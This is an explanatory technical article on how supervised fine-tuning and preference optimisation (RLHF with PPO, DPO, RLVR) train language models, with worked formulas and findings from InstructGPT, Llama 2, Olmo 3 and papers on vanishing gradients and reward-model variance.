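# Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation: how the two-stage pipeline works and how its stages interfere

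## How the two stages work

Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation is the usual method for turning a large language model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. In the supervised stage (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), they train it to imitate example answers. In the preference stage, they train it towards answers that people prefer or that another source of reward scores higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, set the pattern, and most developers who publish their methods still use some version of it. The second stage depends on the first because it starts from the model the first produced, and in its classic form a penalty keeps the model being trained close to that starting point throughout.

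### What a base model does with an instruction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in a document. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given, including an instruction. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. If someone asks OpenAI's base model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then another about the big bang, which is sensible if the text is a list of writing prompts.

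Making a language model larger does not by itself stop it from continuing a prompt with unwanted text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, shows the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, responding to a French prompt for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. The model returned three more story prompts, none of them about a frog. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

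A pre-trained model often has the ability to answer a question even when it fails to do so. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it replied with multiple-choice options, but on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt also helped. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said the later training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Lambert thinks this description fits when the later training is light, but doesn't fit well when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute, as it increasingly does.

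### Imitating example answers

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, which a person or another model has written. Training lowers the negative log-probability of the example answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole answer has probability 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. If training raises the last token's probability to 0.5, the answer's probability doubles and the loss falls to 1.61.

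This is the pre-training loss applied to different data, with one change. Lambert describes how trainers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers but not users' questions. Trainers also wrap each turn in special markers. After enough examples, the model writes an answer whenever the marker for the assistant's turn appears, and stops at the end of that turn.

The fine-tuning loss rewards the model for assigning probability to the exact tokens of the example. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this differs from rewarding good answers. The loss has no term that separates an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both differ from the example's tokens. It also gives poor examples as much weight as good ones. In training, each token follows the example's own earlier tokens, but in use it follows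 tokens the model has just generated, so one odd choice can lead the model into text unlike anything in its training data. The dataset also doesn't mark any answer as one to avoid, so other answers lose probability only because the total must come to one.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The preference stage uses judgments about several answers to the same prompt. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to score them or write a first-rate one. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

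To turn comparisons into a number that training can maximise, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose one answer scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will pick the first answer 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give an even chance, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

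A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Trainers fit it to a dataset $D$ of comparisons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

with $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ for the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ for the one the judge rejected. In the example with scores 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the judge chose the other, so most of the correction goes to pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order. Because a constant added to every score changes nothing, trainers fix the zero point by hand. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average.

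### Training the policy against the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting such a reward model and then training the policy to score well on it. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the average score of answers that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the weight β sets the price of that distance. In practice trainers subtract the penalty from the reward answer by answer:

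$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the policy gives an answer four times the probability that the reference model gives it, the answer's score falls by 0.14 with β = 0.1. With β = 1, it falls by 1.39, which is more than the better answer's advantage in the example above.

In the direction used here, the KL divergence averages over the policy's own answers, so it heavily penalises writing things that the reference model would almost never write, but only lightly penalises no longer writing things that it would. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy always gives the first, the divergence is only 0.69, whereas in the other direction it would be infinite.

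Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason in their experiments on style. Their judges rated only qualities such as whether a passage was positive in tone, so the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

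The standard algorithm for this objective has been PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that works in limited steps. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and each answer gets a score with the penalty taken off. A further network, the value function, predicts the reward to expect, and the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction is the advantage, $A$. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more probable and tokens with a negative one less. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises

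$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside that interval. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a token that worked out well brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth. Lambert puts common practice at one to four updates per batch, after which the policy generates fresh answers.

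Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping compares the policy with its state a few updates earlier, and this comparison point resets with each batch, so many small steps can still move the policy far from the reference model. Of the two, only the KL penalty depends on the total distance from that model.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF in this form needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and often a value function, and the policy has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route to the same objective, known as DPO. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which they rearranged to express an answer's reward through the probabilities that the best policy and the reference model give it. The rearranged formula contains one quantity that is expensive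 to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone and so cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. It rests on an implicit reward $h_\theta$ for each answer:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The loss compares the implicit rewards of the two answers in a pair:

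$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The implicit reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, with the difference multiplied by β. It is positive if the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference model does, and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Like the reward-model loss described earlier, the loss converts the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers into a predicted probability of the observed choice, and penalises low probabilities. With a larger β, a smaller change from the reference model is enough to account for a given preference.

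At the start of training the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. Suppose that after some training, with β = 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ has risen by 2 and that of the rejected answer $y_l$ has fallen by 3. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, their difference is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The weight on the update grows as the implicit reward of $y_l$ rises relative to that of $y_w$, so in this example it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

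On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Those models are small and the tasks narrow by present standards. The practical difference is that PPO learns from answers the current policy has just generated (on-policy data), while DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. Even if those pairs came from the starting model, they become less typical of the policy as it changes.

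### Where the supervised model enters

The preference stage uses the supervised model in two ways. Trainers initialise the policy with its parameters, and they keep a frozen copy as the reference model, which is used in both the KL penalty and the implicit rewards of the DPO loss.

The SFT model also generates most of the answers that people compare. In the standard description by Rafailov and colleagues, it generates both answers in each pair. In practice, Stiennon and colleagues also included human-written summaries and outputs from the current policy and various baselines. For InstructGPT, most of the compared outputs came from supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO. A reward model fitted to such pairs has learned mainly to tell apart the kinds of answer that the SFT model tends to give.

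The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced, but this is not necessary. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs on the model as it was before reinforcement learning fine-tuning. In InstructGPT, the value function started as a copy of the reward model, and many of the training prompts came from customers trying earlier versions trained only on demonstrations.

DPO depends on the match between the reference model and the preference data, so Rafailov and colleagues used a substitute when the SFT model behind a public dataset was unavailable. They first trained a model to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset, then used it as the reference. This was meant to reduce the gap between the distribution that produced the pairs and the reference distribution used in the loss.

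### InstructGPT

The method had worked on summaries before OpenAI applied it to instructions in general. Ziegler and colleagues tried it on news articles and Reddit posts in 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a model whose summaries of Reddit posts were preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times larger. InstructGPT applied the same procedure to the requests customers typed into OpenAI's test interface, which ranged from brainstorming and fiction to classification.

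About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers for 16 passes. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team trained the reward model on all the pairs from a prompt together, because it overfitted after a single pass when the pairs were shuffled into one dataset. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, since training it at the larger size could be unstable. PPO then trained the policy on about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels, with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. The final version added a term that continued some ordinary pre-training, to limit drops in performance on standard benchmarks.

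Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. These figures reflect both stages together. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT also beat the SFT model of the same size in about 73% of cases, which shows that preference training added a good deal to the gain from imitation. The largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing to train and the PPO run took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training.

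The human judgements were noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with just under 70% accuracy. A separate set of labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the others, so the result did not just reflect the preferences of the 40 people who had supplied the data. Ouyang and colleagues stated that they had aligned the model to a particular group working under particular instructions, and made no claim about human values in general.

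### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Some tasks don't require human preference judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a mathematical solution with the known result or by running code against tests. This check replaces the reward model, and the policy can train with PPO or a related algorithm, much as before.

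Reward models and programs that check final answers fail in different ways. A reward model estimates what people prefer, and a policy that moves far from the answers the reward model was trained on can score highly with text that nobody would like. A checking program applies the same standard throughout training, but it accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning and can't assess tact, clarity or whether a request should be refused. One of the main reasons for the KL penalty is therefore weaker with verifiable rewards, and Lambert notes that many trainers now switch the penalty off for reasoning tasks. Training then still starts from the SFT model, but no penalty keeps the policy close to it, so results about the reference model's influence in RLHF may not apply to RLVR, or vice versa.

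The same algorithm can be used with different kinds of reward. A researcher can fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, or run DPO, on pairs in which the "preferred" answer is the correct one. The preferences may also come from another language model acting as judge, in which case humans contribute only the judge's instructions.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Published recipes have grown longer since InstructGPT. The table below follows *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), supplemented by Lambert's book. Only the Olmo 3 row comes from the developers' own report.

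| Model | Stages in order | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | SFT, reward model, PPO | Human comparisons |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Six rounds of: reward model, selection of the best sampled answers, SFT, DPO | Preferences |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Preferences, then automatic checks |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the model's own selected answers, reinforcement learning | Automatic checks, joined at the end by preference reward models |
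| Olmo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Preference pairs, then automatic checks and other rewards |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi, 2026) | SFT, separate specialist models, distillation into one model | Varies by specialist |

Olmo 3 is the most open of these, since its developers released the data, the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that reasons at length before answering and another that answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and the reasoning model gained at each stage. A third model skipped SFT and DPO and began reinforcement learning from the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the three stages after pre-training took about 9 of the 56 days of training, including repeated runs to choose settings.

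Olmo 3 doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Its developers included instruction data and reasoning examples late in pre-training to prepare the base model for the later stages. A modern base model is thus often more than a model that only continues text, as GPT-3 was. The final stage of Olmo 3's training, although called RLVR, also used general chat prompts, for which a program can't check whether an answer is correct.

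In the reasoning models that followed DeepSeek R1, the first round of SFT has a narrower job. In the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, as did Lambert, describes it as a "cold start" that provides enough imitation to get reinforcement learning under way, whereas SFT used to be a generally useful stage in its own right. He adds that DPO has largely dropped out of the leading recipes, and that preferences are now one of the rewards in the reinforcement-learning stage. SFT's role has shrunk relative to reinforcement learning, but its datasets have grown. InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstration prompts. By Lambert's count, Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them synthetic, and DeepSeek R1 used about 800,000 in a later SFT round, drawn from a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning.

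Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then combine them. Xiaomi's developers train each specialist with SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own domain, and merge the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A single student model generates answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of whichever specialist covers the subject. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each use more than ten such teachers. Lambert and Timbers suggest that developers use specialists because training mathematics, code and multi-step tool use in one run eventually makes these abilities interfere with one another, and because separate teams can build separate specialists. MAI-Thinking-1's developers instead train three specialists by reinforcement learning, combine them by SFT on their reasoning, and finish with one more round of reinforcement learning.

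It is uncertain how well this describes the most capable commercial models, because their developers do not publish full recipes. In the public specialist recipes, each teacher still learns first by imitation and then by reward.

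## What preference training needs from the supervised model

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If all the answers score about the same, there is no better answer to reinforce and the policy barely changes. This cold-start problem is a large part of why most recipes put SFT before reward-based training. A base model that replies to a question with more questions fails every time, and its failures all score about the same. After SFT, the model at least attempts the task, and some attempts score higher than others.

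### Eight answers that score alike

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the expected reward rises fastest. For one prompt it is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Each answer's log-probability gets a push in proportion to its advantage, which here is the distance of its reward above or below the average. Trainers estimate this from a handful of samples. The table gives two invented groups of eight:

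| | Scores | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.10 | between −0.01 and +0.01 |
| Different | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.30 | +0.6 for two answers, −0.2 for six |

In the second group, training pushes two answers up strongly and the other six down. In the first group, the largest push is a sixtieth of that size, and such small score differences may just be noise. Adding 0.8 to every score in the first group would not change the pushes, so training stalls whether the eight answers are equally good or equally bad. The KL penalty does not push the policy either, because its gradient is zero while the policy and the reference model are identical.

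Some of this is bad luck in sampling. Suppose a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other, and the policy is correct once in 1,000 tries. Then 99.2% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer. If the policy is correct one time in five, only 17% of groups contain none. Drawing more samples would help, but a second difficulty remains even with unlimited samples. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Let $z$ be the internal score of the correct answer relative to everything else, and $p$ its probability. Raising $z$ increases the expected reward at the rate $p(1-p)$, but it increases the log-probability, which SFT maximises, at the rate $1-p$. With $p$ = 0.001 the two rates are 0.001 and 0.999, so a demonstration of the correct answer moves the model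 about a thousand times as strongly as the reward does.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

In this two-way case the gradient $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of the reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general connection of this kind for models that generate tokens through softmax. Writing $V(x;\theta)$ for the expected reward on a prompt, they showed that

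$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's internal scores respond to changes in its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the policy would give. Reducing the standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a prompt can have almost no gradient while its answers are still poor. The same holds for PPO, whose gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each batch.

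Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem. They rescale the update for the whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards don't vary still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

The bound contains constants that can be large, so it doesn't show how often real prompts have this problem. Razin and colleagues therefore tested two small pre-trained models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the seven, many prompts had almost no spread in reward and a low average reward. These included NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage) and ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence). Such inputs look unlike ordinary text, and the pre-trained model often just continued them. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning tended to change the reward more on prompts with a wider initial spread, with a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.05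 for SFT.

On NarrativeQA's training prompts, reinforcement learning reached a reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 after SFT. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all gave lower training rewards than the default settings. Part of the difference between 0.10 and 0.54 came from what the model learned from the demonstrations, but the gain during reinforcement learning itself was also 5 to 18 times larger after some SFT. After SFT on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. This suggests that SFT helped here mostly by getting reinforcement learning started, a view that *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends to reasoning models.

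Reinforcement learning might still have failed because it never sampled a good answer. To rule this out, the team built small classification tasks where they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to divide its probability among certain labels, and then, for some examples, rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning made little progress on those examples, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward. They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/STD², whereas the time SFT needs grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/STD. With a standard deviation of 0.01, these quantities are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants.

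The rewards in these experiments were automatic metrics and classifiers, none learned from human feedback, and the models are tiny by current standards. Many newer base models have seen instructions during pre-training, so fewer prompts should leave them with no spread in reward. Some developers now start reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The theorem also applies to the newer models, but its bad case occurs less often.

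### Why a more accurate reward model can be slower

With a learned reward model, scores can be alike for another reason. The policy's answers may differ in quality while the reward model gives them nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy:

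$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Their main theorem shows that the time training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the starting reward variance, averaged over prompts, to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The 2023 theorem didn't rule out such growth. The bound applies to gains in the true quality of the answers as well as in the reward model's score.

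Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores the distance between scores. Suppose a policy gives four answers equal probability, and their true order from worst to best is A, B, C, D. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It orders every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125. Another scores them 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 1. It reverses the order of A, B and C, so it gets three of the six pairs wrong, but its variance is 0.157, more than a thousand times larger. Training against the second model soon moves probability to D, the best answer, while training against the first changes the policy very slowly.

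Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. Even in the fast case, the time needed is inversely proportional to the probability that the starting policy gives to a good answer. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast progress and others to slow progress. Accuracy still matters, because low accuracy makes it more likely that the score will rise without quality improving.

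Multiplying the flat scores by a large number didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments. The paper suggests this is because a gradient estimated from samples is mostly noise when the true gradient is nearly zero, and multiplying the rewards multiplies the noise as well. Scores can also vary a lot between prompts but very little among answers to the same prompt. Variation between prompts doesn't help the policy improve, because the policy controls only the answers.

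For the main experiment, the team ran SFT on the open model Pythia-2.8B with 10,000 examples. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges to supply the "true" reward, so the results are about simulated preferences. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. Some pairs came from the SFT model, and the rest contained answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The team put the scores on a common scale, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

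| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the SFT model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the SFT model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

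After one epoch of reinforcement learning, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. The reward model's accuracy on the SFT model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the 0.83 fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 in three variants with a smaller Pythia model. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the rise in the true reward in every variant, though in one the correlation was only 0.29. Variance therefore appears to predict the speed of training reliably, but whether it also predicts better answers depends on the reward model being accurate enough.

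Progress was slow with the flattened reward despite its perfect accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team made that reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts, which almost removes them from training. Comparing learned reward models with the unaltered true reward is a fairer test. Over the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

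### Why the best reward model depends on the starting policy

Reward variance depends on how probable each answer is, and the SFT model sets those probabilities at the start of preference training. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else, but the excellent answer is different for each. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer and almost never the second can learn from the first reward model but not from the second, and the reverse is true for a policy with the opposite tendency. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen even when both policies start with the same average quality. Their proof, like the one for the result on perfectly accurate reward models, assumes a simplified policy in which each answer has its own adjustable score.

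In tests of four public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 after SFT, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best, raising the true reward by 0.320, while the others raised it by 0.280 or less. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B came last with 0.097, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first with 0.124. RM-Tulu-V2-8B scores only 74.5 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scores 90.9. Another of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every starting policy and the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model's accuracy was low.

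The pattern was much less pronounced with starting policies of about 3 billion parameters. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for all three policies, although its lead on one was within the margin of error. Developers have good reason to test a reward model on the SFT model they plan to train before choosing it, but these experiments don't show that the benchmark leader will usually be the wrong choice.

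### The answers people compare

The supervised model matters again when developers collect comparisons. Lambert describes a common working assumption that the best comparisons are loosely on-policy, meaning that the answers should come from the model in training or a close relative. In the first round, that is usually the SFT model. Lambert notes that there is little public evidence for this assumption, though several developers' reports fit it. The assumption doesn't apply to the demonstrations used for SFT, which can come from people or a quite different model.

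In the table above, the reward model trained only on the SFT model's answers ordered 66.0% of such answers correctly, compared with 58.7% for the one trained only on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback's answers, the first reward model scored 63.0% and the second 76.2%. A developer relying on a benchmark of other models' answers would therefore have picked the reward model that was worse at judging the SFT model's answers.

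A judge can rank only the answers it is given. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer may itself be wrong, only less so than the other. The reward model can still learn from such a pair which of two poor answers is better, but it has to extrapolate to score a good answer that the SFT model never wrote.

Extrapolation becomes a bigger problem as training goes on. Suppose the SFT model writes summaries of 40 to 80 words, and people prefer the longer ones within that range. They would dislike a 200-word summary, but they never see one, so a reward model that learns "longer is better" fits all the comparisons well. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the summaries to raise the score, and continues past the length at which people would have objected. Because training optimises for high scores, it tends to find the regions where the reward model scores too high.

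*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets this out formally. Reward model training finds the best approximation to human judgement for answers drawn from the SFT policy. If the reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, the best approximation for those answers isn't the best for others. As the policy shifts, the gradient computed from the old reward model no longer points reliably towards what people want. Even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind and unlimited reinforcement learning, training may not reach the best policy. The KL penalty limits this shift, but it restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

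The other remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is the best-known early example. Meta checked 180 examples and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It then stopped collecting demonstrations, at 27,540, and put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was. Meta sampled the two answers with different degrees of randomness so that they would vary.

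Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. The developers warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on a new distribution of answers, so before each new round of tuning they gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions. They also started the reward model from a chat-model checkpoint so that both models would have the same knowledge. A reward model with different knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

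The repeated rounds kept the reward model up to date but made its task harder. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model's preference matched the annotator's on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. The share of these near-ties grew over successive batches. The developers changed the loss so that a strongly preferred answer had to outscore the other answer by a wider margin. Razin and colleagues suggest that wider margins might raise reward variance, but they haven't tested this.

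Llama 2 doesn't support a strict rule against using other models' answers. Its developers kept public preference datasets in the mixture because they saw no harm from them and thought the extra variety might help the reward model generalise. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each of which trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO.

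A weak supervised model is therefore expensive. Lambert describes contracts in which comparisons arrive weekly over about six weeks, on a schedule that is hard to change. A team with poor early checkpoints can end up paying for comparisons of answers from models it has little confidence in.

### How much supervised data is enough

If SFT mainly serves to get preference training started, a small amount might be enough. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested this in more than 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions, and grade-school mathematics. For each task, the researchers varied the total number of training examples from 100 to 20,000 and used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of them for SFT. The rest were preference pairs, used mainly for DPO. All the runs used LoRA, which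 trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. Above that, mixtures of SFT and preference data did better, and a larger share of preference data usually helped, as long as some SFT data remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. Adding preference data helped less in mathematics, where even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone.

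The trend did not hold when SFT was removed altogether. Applying DPO directly to the base model improved smaller models little or not at all. With enough data, it helped larger models with summaries and instructions, but much less with mathematics. Running SFT first, with under 10% of the budget, raised results by 15 to 20% on mathematical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

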